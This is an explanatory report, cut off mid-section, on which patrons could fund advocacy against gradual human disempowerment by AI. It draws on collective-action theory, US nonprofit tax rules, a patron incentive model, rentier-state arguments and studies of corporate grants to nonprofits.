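# Who could sponsor organized representation of human interests against AI-driven disempowerment

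## Why opposition to AI-driven disempowerment needs a sponsor

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea as an alternative to the more familiar scenario of an abrupt AI takeover. If the paper is right, nearly everyone would lose influence a little at a time, while the early gains would go to the companies that build and deploy AI.

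People who share that kind of loss rarely organize against it unless an outside person or organization pays to found or sustain an advocacy group. Political scientists call this outsider a patron, or sponsor. It is far from obvious who could be the patron here, since those best able to pay may profit from AI.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Markets and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the larger reason is that these systems cannot run without people. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labor, a share that has held steady for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. Companies make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money to spend, and they have that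 money mostly because employers need their work.

States similarly depend on their citizens to pay taxes and to work as soldiers and clerks, and they need most people to obey the law most of the time without coercion. This gives citizens some power even over a dictator, whose soldiers can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar revenue, to illustrate that a government has less reason to answer to its citizens when it does not have to tax them. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits, and policed the country with automated surveillance, would be in much the same position.

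This argument rests on incentives and historical parallels. A skeptic could object that labor's share of income has held steady through a century of new machines, which suggests that people are still about as necessary to the economy as before. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with them across nearly all cognitive work. Much of the argument depends on whether that is true. The researchers also distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay well off through investments or public payments and lose only their say in what happens, from a severe one, in which they struggle to afford necessities. The milder outcome is probably harder to organize against, because people would have no financial losses to alert them.

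People would not necessarily notice AI-driven disempowerment and coordinate to stop it, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Companies that profit from replacing workers have reason to spend some of that profit on lobbying and persuasion, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and success brings in more profit to spend. Meanwhile, the usual means of resistance become less effective. A strike, for example, does much less harm to an employer who can hand the work to AI. An organization that people build while employers and governments still need them therefore starts with bargaining power that a later one would lack.

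### Why a large group with a common interest stays unorganized

An older argument gives reason to doubt that people would coordinate, even if no company lobbied. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued, against the common assumption, that people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to further it. Once somebody has won the benefit, it goes to everyone in the group, including those who did nothing. Each person sees that their own contribution will not noticeably change the result, and that they will share in any benefit whether or not they contribute, so they keep their money. Economists call this free riding. Olson held that it happens in large groups even when the members agree unanimously on the goal and how to reach it.

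A hypothetical example shows how lopsided the incentives can be. Suppose a policy would cost 300 million people $100 each, or $30 billion, and bring five firms $4 billion each, or $20 billion. The country would be $10 billion worse off. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every $50 million spent by either side shifts the policy's chance of passing by five percentage points in that side's favor.

A firm that spends $50 million on lobbying adds five percentage points to its chance of a $4 billion gain. That increase is worth $200 million, or four dollars for every dollar spent, so the lobbying would be worthwhile even if the other four firms spent nothing. A citizen who gives $50 to the opposition lowers the policy's chance of passing by five millionths of a percentage point. If the citizen has $100 at stake, that reduction is worth about five ten-thousandths of a cent. To be worth $50, the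 gift would have to lower the chance by 50 percentage points.

Yet the citizens as a group would get a better return on their spending than the firms. Each dollar spent against the policy saves the citizens an expected $30 in total, while each dollar spent for it brings the five firms an expected $20. One dollar from every citizen would raise $300 million, more than the $250 million the firms would have if each put in $50 million. But no single citizen has a selfish reason to start, because the savings are spread across all 300 million. A patron with $50 million and no need to earn it back could fund the opposition that the citizens won't fund themselves.

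Group size also affects bargaining. Olson (2008), in the dictionary entry *collective action*, pointed out that when an industry has two large firms, each is affected by what the other does, so they have reason to negotiate until both contribute. Among a million people, nobody notices when one person fails to contribute, and there is nobody to negotiate with.

Some large groups do organize, and Olson attributed this to selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. Unions had the closed shop, where workers had to join to hold the job. American farm organizations deducted dues from the rebates that farm cooperatives paid their customers. Associations of doctors and lawyers offer publications, referrals and insurance. The unemployed have no such incentives because they cannot make membership a condition of employment, and they have no workplace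 to picket. This is a bad sign for people whom AI displaces, who would lose their workplace along with their wage. Olson also listed consumers and taxpayers among the groups that stay unorganized, and most of the people whom gradual disempowerment would affect belong to those groups.

Olson acknowledged that his theory assumes people count mainly their own gains, and he thought it of little use for philanthropic lobbies, in which people campaign for a group other than their own. He also allowed that a member of a large group might rationally contribute if they expected an immense benefit, as believers in a utopia do. Fear of human extinction might make contributing rational too, but the stake would have to be enormous. At the odds in the example, a citizen who valued their own potential loss at $10 million would still expect only one cent back for each dollar. Someone who cares about everyone's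 losses, however, would count the $30 return. Olson's argument therefore allows for altruistic patrons but gives no assurance that any will appear.

### Concern without matching organization

Voting is a partial exception because it takes so little effort that people do it without weighing the return. Olson illustrated this with Samuel Johnson's remark that the English of his day would happily vote to bring back their exiled royal family but would not give twenty shillings to make it happen. Americans may likewise be willing to vote according to their views on AI but not to give money to advance them.

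In a late-September poll of 2,140 US adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported a similar share, 63%, in February, so the result does not appear to be peculiar to one pollster. About eight in ten AP-NORC respondents wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, which is more relevant to disempowerment than their views on speed.

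The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September, found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Independent safety standards for those companies had the support of 86%, even if they slowed development, while 9% were opposed. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Neither is quite the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

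Question wording affects such figures considerably, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys. Many people choose a middle answer when offered one (37% did in Pew's summer survey), but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. In Pew's, 52% were "more concerned than excited" and 9% were the reverse, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. The United States is unusual in this. Gallup found more positive than negative feeling in 34 of 37 countries, as Chalfant (2026) reported in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*.

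People can tell an interviewer that AI is moving too fast without joining or funding an organization. Even voting, which takes little effort, gives them no clear way to act on that view, since 39% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either party. On Olson's account, public opinion can stay broad and fairly strong for years without producing an organization of matching size.

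### Who might pay, and what the law lets the money do

Five kinds of sponsor are plausible enough to examine. Labor unions already collect dues from workers and bargain on their behalf. Independent foundations have endowments, make grants, and don't have to satisfy customers or voters. AI developers have money and know the technology better than anyone, and some say publicly that it needs limits. Governments can pay for representation out of taxes or compel others to pay. The fifth candidate is a pair of funds that are still mostly proposals for AI. A windfall fund would hold unusually large AI profits or AI company shares for public benefit, and a dividend fund would pay its returns to members of the public in cash.

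In the United States, the political work a patron can fund depends heavily on the legal form of the organization it funds. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung 2025), written for Congress, describes the main tax categories. A 501(c)(3) organization is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, it must stay out of election campaigns and keep its lobbying small.

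A charity may choose a numerical test that limits its lobbying to 20% of its first $500,000 of expenditure, 15% of the second $500,000, 10% of the third and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity with a $1.5 million budget can therefore spend $225,000 on lobbying. One with a $17 million budget reaches the $1 million ceiling, which does not rise with further growth. The ceiling is $250,000 for appeals that urge the public to press legislators. Fewer than 2% of eligible charities choose this test. For the others, lobbying must be "no substantial part" of what they do, a standard with no fixed limit. Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation, so a charity can still publish nonpartisan research and approach executive agencies about other matters.

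Private foundations are charities that get their money from a few sources, often a single donor, and they face stricter rules than other charities. *Private foundation taxable expenditures*, from the IRS, the US tax agency, lists lobbying and attempts to sway a particular election among the spending on which a foundation owes tax. However, according to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a foundation can generally give untaxed general support to a public charity that lobbies, provided it does not earmark the grant for lobbying. It can also fund groups that are not public charities, but the IRS then requires "expenditure responsibility", meaning the foundation must monitor how the recipient spends the grant.

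A 501(c)(4) organization, or social welfare organization, has far more freedom. According to Chung, it may lobby without limit and may campaign in elections as long as campaigning is not its primary activity, and the public generally cannot see who its large donors are. The same lobbying and campaigning rules apply to unions, under section 501(c)(5), and to trade associations, under 501(c)(6).

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It must disclose its donors, but a donor can be a 501(c)(4) that keeps its own donors private. A company or a rich individual can also work through a limited liability company (LLC) that they own. Such an LLC usually claims no tax exemption, so the limits on exempt organizations do not apply to it. It can make grants, invest for profit, hire lobbyists and give to super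 PACs, subject to lobbying and election laws. It does not file the public return that a charity files. A patron with enough money can use several of these forms at once, such as a foundation to pay for research and a 501(c)(4) to lobby on the basis of that research.

The candidates differ so much that a common set of questions is the only fair way to compare them. Four seem to matter most:

1. Where does its money come from? A patron that lives on members' dues depends on those members keeping their jobs, and one that lives on shares depends on the companies behind the shares.
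2. What does it stand to lose if the advocacy succeeds? In the worked example, a patron that owned part of the five firms would be paying to shrink its own wealth.
3. What may it lawfully fund? Research alone rarely stops a bill, and some of the richest patrons may pay for little else without a tax penalty.
4. Can it withdraw? Gradual disempowerment would take years, and a group whose patron can leave at the next budget round has reason to avoid offending that patron, even if the patron never threatens to go.

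## Theory: which patrons have reason to pay, and how AI wealth changes it

American workers, farmers and doctors have all had powerful lobbies, even though free riding should keep large groups from lobbying. Theorists have two main explanations. One is that an organization people join for other reasons funds the lobby, and the other is that someone outside the group pays for it. Either source could fund a lobby against AI-driven disempowerment, but AI may weaken both.

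### Lobbying as a by-product

Olson found that the large economic lobbies in the United States all belonged to organizations with some other purpose. He called the lobby a by-product of the organization. People join a union because the job requires it, or because they want the union's help with their employer. The union can then spend part of their dues on lobbying, which few of them would have paid for separately.

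An organization can do this only if it has selective incentives. A purely political group usually has none, because it sells nothing and a democracy is unlikely to let it compel membership. Olson compared the solution to a tied sale, in which people who want a private benefit such as insurance must also pay for some lobbying.

People will pay the extra charge only if they cannot get the same benefit for less elsewhere, so the organization needs some protection from competitors. *On the Efficiency of By-Product Lobbying* (Mayer 2002) models this formally with an industry association that has a monopoly over some private good. The association raises money for lobbying more efficiently when it can charge members different prices, and it often can because it knows a lot about them.

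Olson's best evidence was the history of American unions. The early ones had mainly political aims and did not last. Unions became stable and powerful only after they turned to bargaining with employers, who could make membership a condition of the job. The Wagner Act of 1935, which made unions with compulsory membership much easier to organize, also came before unions had much weight in politics. In Britain, people had long taken for granted that union members might refuse to work alongside nonmembers, but they argued bitterly over whether members should pay into the Labour Party automatically. Voters seem to tolerate compulsion for bargaining but not for politics.

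By-product lobbying needs no rich donor, which is a great advantage for people whom AI may displace. But it lasts only as long as the organization's main business. If a union's members lose their jobs to AI, the union loses their dues and can no longer afford to lobby for them.

The main business does not have to depend on employment, though. Jack Walker's *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983) describes how the American Association of Retired Persons and its twin, an association of retired teachers, grew from about 750,000 members in 1965 to 13 million in 1979. Medical insurance, trips and discounts attracted most of them. The members were largely retired, which makes this a hopeful precedent for people without jobs, but they had pensions to spend. Few other groups have copied the method. Only about 15% of the citizen groups in Walker's survey (groups open to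 people of any occupation) offered insurance.

By-product funding also makes leaders less dependent on members' agreement. Olson pointed out that people who stay for the private benefits may keep paying even when they disagree with the lobbying. Leaders who worried about AI could therefore spend money on it before most members cared, but leaders could just as freely make a comfortable deal with AI companies if they preferred that.

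### Money from outside the group

Walker answered Olson by arguing that many groups get their money from outside their membership. In his 1980 and 1981 survey of national interest groups, which excluded unions, 89% of citizen groups had received outside help to get started, compared with 34% of groups whose members worked in for-profit businesses.

However, according to a survey of founders in *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization*, most public interest groups formed because independent organizers wanted them, and only a minority formed at a patron's request. This is compatible with Walker's figures, since an organizer with a plan can still need a patron's money. So patrons often choose among plans that other people bring to them, and a plan that no patron likes may never become an organization.

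*Resources and Agendas* (2021) restates Walker's view as two routes to organizing an interest, through an existing membership base or through access to patronage and similar resources. AI could make the membership route harder by eliminating the workplaces where people already know one another. Organizing would then depend more on patrons, and many of the richest patrons may own a good deal of AI.

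### The shared-interest argument

The worry about such patrons is easier to test as a set of premises:

1. People who are gradually losing influence to AI will not pay for enough advocacy themselves, so lasting advocacy on their behalf depends on patrons.
2. As AI takes over more work, a growing share of the money that patrons could give will be AI-linked wealth, meaning assets or income whose value rises and falls with AI companies.
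3. Advocacy that succeeded in preserving people's influence would reduce the value of AI-linked wealth.
4. Patrons rarely pay for advocacy that they expect to cost them more than it is worth to them.

If all four are true, patrons with reason to fund such advocacy will hold a shrinking share of the available money, while the need for that advocacy grows. This is a tendency, so there could still be a rich patron who is an exception, and even one could fund a great deal of advocacy.

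Whether success would reduce AI-linked wealth depends heavily on the reform. A tax on automated work or a law reserving certain decisions for people would probably cut AI profits, but safety rules that made customers trust AI more might increase them. Walker judged that patrons are unlikely to support groups that do not share their general approach to social policy. He was writing about political outlook, which often, but not always, aligns with financial interest.

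### A model of one patron's decision

The model below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a campaign costs *c* and raises the chance of a reform by *p*. The reform is worth *V* to the patron, which can include whatever the patron would give to see other people better off. The patron also has AI-linked wealth *W*, and the reform would reduce that wealth by a fraction *d*. On average, then, the campaign brings the patron a benefit of *pV* and a loss of *pdW*, on top of the cost *c*. It is worth paying for if

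*p*(*V* − *dW*) > *c*, which is the same as *V* > *dW* + *c*/*p*.

Let *c* be $10 million, *p* one percentage point and *d* 2%. A patron with no AI wealth spends $10 million for a 1-in-100 chance of changing the outcome, so it has reason to pay only if the reform is worth more than $1 billion to it. A patron with $50 billion in AI-linked wealth would also lose $1 billion if the reform passed, so the reform has to be worth more than $2 billion to it.

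The same reasoning shows when a patron should pay to stop the reform. The results below assume that spending $10 million against it would lower its chance of success by one percentage point.

| AI-linked wealth | Loss if the reform passes | Patron should support the reform if it values it above | Patron should oppose the reform if it values it below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $1 billion | Never, unless it dislikes the reform for other reasons |
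| $50 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $0 |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $11 billion | $9 billion |

A patron that values the reform at $3 billion would support it with up to $100 billion in AI-linked wealth, stay out with between $100 billion and $200 billion, and pay to defeat it with more than $200 billion. AI wealth can therefore add to the opposition's money as well as reduce the advocates'.

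That calculation holds *V* fixed, which is the model's largest omission, because greater wealth also makes giving easier. Somebody with $500 billion will miss a billion dollars much less than somebody with $50 billion. Suppose instead that each patron would give up a fixed percentage of its total wealth for the reform, and that all of its wealth is AI-linked. For a patron with $50 billion, that percentage has to exceed 4% for the campaign to be worthwhile. For one with $500 billion, it has to exceed only 2.2%, because the campaign's cost is a trivial share of the patron's wealth.

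On this version, a patron that grows richer from AI becomes more willing to pay. But a patron with $500 billion in AI shares needs to be willing to give up 2.2%, compared with only 0.2% for a patron with $500 billion in other assets. Among very large fortunes, the share that depends on AI matters more than the size. A patron that went from $50 billion in other assets to $500 billion in AI shares would see its threshold rise only slightly, from 2% to 2.2%. The model therefore suggests that equally rich patrons will differ a lot depending on what they own, but it does not prove that AI wealth will make patrons less generous overall.

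The calculation leaves out several other important factors. If several patrons could afford the campaign, each might wait for another to pay, which is free riding on a smaller scale. Opponents would probably respond by spending more, so $10 million could buy a smaller increase in the chance of success. A patron can reduce its conflict of interest by selling its AI shares first, but that is much easier for a foundation than for a company's founder, whose shares may carry control of the company. The law also restricts what some patrons can fund, and a charity that may pay only for research might not be able to raise the chance of success by even one percentage point.

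The ideal patron in this model has a lot to gain from reform and little AI-linked wealth. A union fits this description while its members have jobs to protect. A foundation does if neither its endowment nor its donor's fortune is tied to AI. An AI developer would have to value reform very highly to accept the losses reform would cause it. The same is true of a windfall fund, because its income would come from AI profits.

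### Governments that live on AI revenue

A government owns few AI shares, but it can depend on AI for tax revenue, much as a rentier state depends on oil. Such a state has less reason to educate its citizens or answer to them.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the theory of rentier states to AI. It argues that governments and companies look after people for two reasons: people bring in taxes and profits, and they can affect whether the powerful stay in power. AI that replaces labor would remove much of the first reason. Drago and Laine expect the result to be worse than the oil curse, because oil states still need some workers. Oil states also have a reason to develop other industries, since they know the oil will run out, while a state living on AI would have no such deadline.

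They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. As a rough illustration, suppose tax receipts from AI rose and fell in step with AI profits. A reform that cut those profits by 2% would cost a government 0.2% of its revenue if a tenth of that revenue came from AI, and 1.5% if three quarters did. In the model, *dW* would grow with AI revenue, while *V* would shrink because the government would gain less from a healthy and productive workforce. Both changes could weaken a government's reason to pay, whereas growing wealth at least makes it easier for a private patron to give.

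Rentier states have a more mixed record than this suggests. Oman and Equatorial Guinea have had similar resource income, a little over $8,000 per person, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades from the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut deaths among young children from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that oil-rich autocrats provide welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. A government that fears its people can evidently have reason to look after them even if it doesn't need their work. Drago and Laine doubt that the fear would last, because AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless.

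Norway did better still. It had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that Norway and Congo, another example in *The Intelligence Curse*, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. That criticism of the pair is fair, but Drago and Laine also cite a study of many countries, in which most became less democratic after discovering oil while those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI revenue works the same way, governments are more promising patrons where elections already function, and the best time for them to set up lasting funding is before AI revenue becomes dominant.

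The same reader found it implausible that AI would become able to do every job and then stop advancing, while remaining harmless and controlled by a few evenly matched owners. If AI kept advancing, governments might live comfortably on AI revenue only briefly. Rentier states would then be a limited guide to the long run, but the years when governments' incentives begin to change would still matter to anyone seeking public money.

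### Who would have power over the budget

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a similar course of events, which he considers unlikely but catastrophic. He argues that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries largely because unrest threatened their safety and their factories. If AI and robots did the work, strikes would no longer stop production, and elites would have no incentive to pay for a universal basic income or other welfare.

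Carvalho adds that as workers lost their jobs, income tax receipts would fall just when more people needed help. The government would have to strike a deal with the AI industry to move taxes onto companies and capital, and the industry would gain considerable power over how the money was spent. The government could then hardly sponsor a strong opponent of the industry without the industry's consent. But it might not become that dependent, because governments have taxed powerful industries before without giving them control of the budget.

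Even corporate taxes might fail to raise revenue. Carvalho imagines a rich family that owns a car factory and pays tax on its profits, payroll and spending. If the family switches the factory to making robots, and the robots farm its land and run its household, there are no sales or wages left to tax. This seems exaggerated, since the family would still need to buy chips and energy, and a government could tax the land and the factory. A more immediate danger for countries outside the United States is that American AI companies could report their profits in tax havens. Those countries' governments would then have little AI revenue to protect, which would help their independence but leave them with less money to spend.

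One of Carvalho's proposals would reduce the need for a patron. He wants the state to pick some legislators and minor officials at random from ordinary people, as ancient Athens did, so they would not owe their seats to donors. But existing politicians would have to agree to this, and lobbyists could still approach the new legislators once they took office.

### Would rival owners pay for limits on AI?

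AI companies compete with one another, and they and their investors have already funded opposing sides in US elections. This rivalry counts against the premise that successful advocacy would reduce AI-linked wealth, because a rule that hurts one company can help another. If the reform raised the value of the earlier patron's $50 billion in AI-linked wealth by 1%, because it mainly burdened competitors, the patron would gain $500 million. It should then support the reform if it values the reform itself at more than $500 million, which is half the threshold for a patron with no AI wealth.

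Advocates could therefore find AI owners willing to sponsor some rules, perhaps more willing than people with no stake in AI. But the reforms that protect people's influence most directly may be the ones that cost every owner something. A tax on automated work, for example, could reduce the profits of all the leading companies. The rivals would then share an interest in opposing the reform, and the patron would again have to value it at more than $2 billion.

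Carvalho suggests that citizens may have to rely on competing factions of the elite, or on one sympathetic faction, to stand up to the AI industry. But he also warns that AI could unify the elite's interests. The elite might then dispense with elections, which have served partly to share power among its factions. The objection refutes any claim that AI owners will oppose all limits on AI, but it offers much less reassurance about measures that would shift income or power from owners in general to everyone else.

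### Donors who give against their financial interest

Some rich people will support a cause that makes them poorer, contrary to the premise that patrons rarely do. The model allows for this because *V* includes concern for other people. If a reform would save the public $30 billion, a patron who cared about the public's money a tenth as much as their own would value it at $3 billion. That is more than the $2 billion needed for a patron with $50 billion in AI-linked wealth to support the reform. A patron with $500 billion in AI-linked wealth would have to care about the public's money more than a third as much as their own.

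Even an altruistic donor faces this conflict. Someone who plans to give away an entire AI fortune will have less to give to other causes if its value falls, and could sincerely conclude that protecting the fortune does more good than funding the reform.

Walker found that individuals were the boldest patrons in his survey. Of the groups that had received money from individuals, 42% got it as start-up funds with individuals as their only backers. The equivalent figure was 16% for foundations and 13% for government agencies. This shows that individuals will take a chance on a new and possibly controversial group, which is what a new kind of advocacy needs. But the figures don't measure how often individuals fund groups that threaten their own wealth.

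Carvalho doubts that the elite's moral commitments will save democratic institutions. In his scenario, rich families no longer need workers and can withdraw from the rest of society, so they lose the shared identity and sympathy that might have restrained them. His prediction is about a more advanced stage of AI. People with AI fortunes today still depend on employees and live among other citizens, and some may feel strongly that they owe the public something.

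A few exceptional donors would be enough to found an organization, so AI wealth doesn't make sponsorship impossible. The premise still holds for most patrons, though, and an organization that depends on a few unusual people is fragile, since they can die, lose interest or change their minds.

### Human owners and cheap persuasion

Others doubt that people in general would lose control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that people would stop earning wages but points out that some would still own capital. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to capital and so to its human owners. If they did earn wages, competition could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can build more computers quickly. Governments could also tax any wages above that cost. And as long as humans had most of the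 money, they would decide what kinds of culture were profitable to produce.

Advocates would depend less on patrons if every human kept a fair share of capital, but the essay concedes that only a small fraction of people would own much capital and that economic power would become significantly more concentrated. It even treats most people losing influence while a few owners keep theirs as much more convincing than everyone being disempowered. This supports the premise that AI-linked wealth will make up a growing share of the money available to patrons. The essay therefore raises a serious objection to the idea that all humans will lose power, but almost none to the shared-interest argument.

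Wealth might instead concentrate outside AI companies. Carvalho considers a future in which anyone can build and run advanced AI cheaply. The leading developers would lose much of their market power, and the winners would be people who already had capital and connections and could use cheap AI to dominate other markets. Their fortunes would depend less on the share price of any AI developer, but they would still profit from replacing workers, so they would have much the same reason to oppose limits on automation.

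The essay also suggests that people could wait and respond to gradual disempowerment as it happens, when they will understand it better and have more powerful AI to help them. Waiting is reasonable for research that will be easier later, but it looks riskier for sponsorship. Patrons with little AI-linked wealth may be easier to find now than in ten years, and an organization that already has an endowment would not need to persuade the next generation of donors.

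A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that advocates might not need much money. The commenter imagines a future in which pro-human groups fund 1% of AI-generated content and pro-AI groups fund the other 99%. Once AI can produce excellent content cheaply, even 1% of the money might pay for material nearly as engaging as anybody can make. People would then choose whichever message they liked better.

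The writer contrasts this with the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire despite his hostility to aristocrats because few writers on its own side were as witty. Talent would no longer be scarce, so in the model a small *c* could produce a large *p*, and a modest patron might be enough.

The comment was a reply to a writer who had argued that culture also shapes what people want. If so, whoever produces most of the content could change which message people prefer. The earlier writer's example was anonymous social media accounts whose owners have almost no money but influence some of the richest people in the world. The example arguably supports the later comment, since it shows that persuasion can succeed without wealth.

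Cheap persuasion would solve only part of advocates' problem. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, but their opinion has not produced an organization of matching size. AI might also make it cheaper to bargain with employers, draft laws and fight long court cases. However, the other side would have the same help and more money, and relative spending matters more in those contests than in persuasion. Even if AI cut advocates' costs to 1% of what they are now, somebody would still have to pay the remainder.

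### Whether people would resist without a patron

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the premise that people will not organize for themselves. He argues that gradual scenarios treat technology as driving events and people as onlookers. In his view, they include the feedback that worsens the danger but omit the feedback that would slow it, especially conflict.

The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt companies' training data, and the 2023 screenwriters' strike by the Writers Guild of America. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, and Jedlička thinks this may make them better at organizing than earlier victims of automation.

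He is probably right that a slide into powerlessness would meet more opposition than the gradual scenarios suggest. People can become angry enough to act without calculating whether their contribution will change the result. Resistance might also differ between countries, and Jedlička expects the European Union's labor protections and social insurance to soften the effects of job losses there.

But Jedlička also predicts that AI will create supporters with money. Employees of AI companies and of the firms that serve them would depend on the industry's growth for their living, and could join its owners in what he calls an "AI-loyalist" bloc. So although his critique weakens one premise of the shared-interest argument, it strengthens another and extends the argument beyond the very rich. A worker with no shares can still have AI-linked income, and may hesitate to fund a campaign that threatens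 that income.

His examples also suggest that protest and organized representation are different achievements. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters had a union with dues and a contract to negotiate, so they are an example of Olson's by-product theory. Walker observed in 1983 that, of the groups that grew out of the American civil rights and peace movements of the 1960s, most of those without adequate patronage had disappeared.

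## Statistical studies: how funders affect the groups they pay

Walker found that groups without patrons tended to disappear, but this does not show how patrons affect the groups that survive. If a nonprofit starts agreeing with a company in public soon after the company gives it money, the money may have changed the nonprofit's position, or the company may have picked a nonprofit that already agreed with it. Rules that protect a grantee's independence might stop a funder from changing the grantee's position, but they would not make the funder support groups that criticize it.

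Researchers could separate the two explanations by handing out grants at random. None of the studies below did this, so the strength of their evidence about cause and effect depends on what they compared.

### Corporate gifts and comments on regulations

Before a US federal agency makes a rule, it generally has to publish a draft and consider public comments on it. Regulators may discount a company's argument as self-interested unless a group with different interests makes it too, so companies have a reason to want support from nonprofits.

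Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, collected nearly a million comments that organizations submitted on rules between 2003 and 2016. They matched these with the tax records of large American companies' charitable foundations. Their sample had 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits. Each nonprofit had received at least one grant from these foundations and commented on at least one rule.

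The main comparison is between a company and a nonprofit shortly after a gift and the same pair at other times. This controls for any lasting similarity between them. A drug company and a medical charity, for example, often comment on the same health rules even if no money passes between them.

In an average year, a given company and nonprofit had a 0.175% chance of commenting on the same rule. The chance was 76% higher, about 0.31%, when the company had given to the nonprofit that year or the year before. With stricter controls for how active each organization was in each year, the increase was 46%.

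The best evidence that the gifts themselves matter is their timing. Under the strictest controls, gifts made in the year after a comment did not show a similar pattern. They should have if the company and the nonprofit were simply becoming interested in the same issues.

### The method applied to one regulation

For example, the researchers compared what the two sides wrote about a rule on mortgage lending. After the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators proposed that lenders keep 5% of the risk on the mortgages they made, so that they would lose money if the loans went bad. Mortgages that met a strict definition of safety would be exempt.

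In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that promotes affordable housing and credit for low-income families and minorities. Both organizations commented on the rule in 2011. The bank argued that one provision would keep some borrowers from getting a loan. Greenlining argued that requiring a 20% down payment would stop a generation of first-time buyers from owning a home. Both appeared to want a looser definition that would exempt more loans.

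Bertrand and colleagues' method treats such a case in four steps:

1. Combine everything that each organization submitted on the rule that year into one text.
2. Turn each text into a list of numbers that describes its vocabulary, giving more weight to words that appear in few other comments.
3. Score the similarity of the two lists by the cosine of the angle between them. Two texts with the same mix of words score 1.
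4. Compare that score with the scores of other companies and nonprofits that commented on the same rule, and with the scores of the same company and nonprofit on other rules when there was no recent gift.

To illustrate the scoring, suppose only the terms "borrower" and "down payment" counted. If a bank used "borrower" three times and "down payment" four times, and a nonprofit used them four and three times, the score would be (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A nonprofit that used "borrower" five times and never used "down payment" would score only 0.6.

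Greenlining might well have written the same comment without the gift, since its purpose is to help low-income people buy homes. Bertrand and colleagues do not claim that anyone in this case acted deceptively. A single rule provides little evidence about cause, so they averaged over more than 70,000 pairs of comments.

When a donor had recently given to a nonprofit, the two organizations' texts were on average 6.1% of a standard deviation more similar than usual for that pair. The difference is small, and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. Similar vocabulary also doesn't guarantee similar opinions. When the researchers measured how negative each comment was, recent grantees were neither closer to their donors in tone nor further from them than other nonprofits were.

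### Whether regulators took notice

Agencies publish a discussion of the comments alongside each final rule. In one case, Wells Fargo complained that a draft rule on speculative trading by banks would require them to check every transaction separately. In its discussion, the agency acknowledged this complaint and explained a wording change that addressed it. A recent Wells Fargo grantee had also criticized the rule as too complex.

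Bertrand and colleagues tested whether this kind of attention was more common when a company's grantees also commented. If a recent grantee had commented on the same rule, the company's comment was closer to the agency's discussion by 16% of a standard deviation, or 11% after a correction for writing style. Companies with such a grantee also got about 33% more mentions from agencies that often name commenters. When the researchers included every agency, the estimates for mentions were much smaller, and some were no longer statistically significant.

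These results suggest that companies got more attention, but they don't show that gifts changed the law. An agency's discussion can resemble a comment that the agency rejected. A company that cares a lot about a rule may give more, lobby harder and write a better comment. Controlling for each company's spending on lobbying the agency barely changed the estimates, but the researchers could not tell how much of that spending concerned a particular rule.

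Bertrand and colleagues consider two explanations for the overall pattern. Companies may be buying comments, as leaked documents suggest some have done, or they may be funding nonprofits that already agree with them and can then afford to comment. The second explanation seems somewhat unlikely because it requires companies to find the right nonprofit at the right moment, but the data cannot rule it out. In either case, a regulator who doesn't know about the gift could mistake the nonprofit's comment for independent support.

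### Charity that follows committee seats

A company can also use charity to please a legislator without asking anything of the charity. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (*Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, 2020) studied the grants of 324 corporate foundations from 1998 to 2014. They identified the issues each company lobbied on most and the congressional committees that handled them. They checked whether a foundation gave more in a district when the district's representative joined one of those committees.

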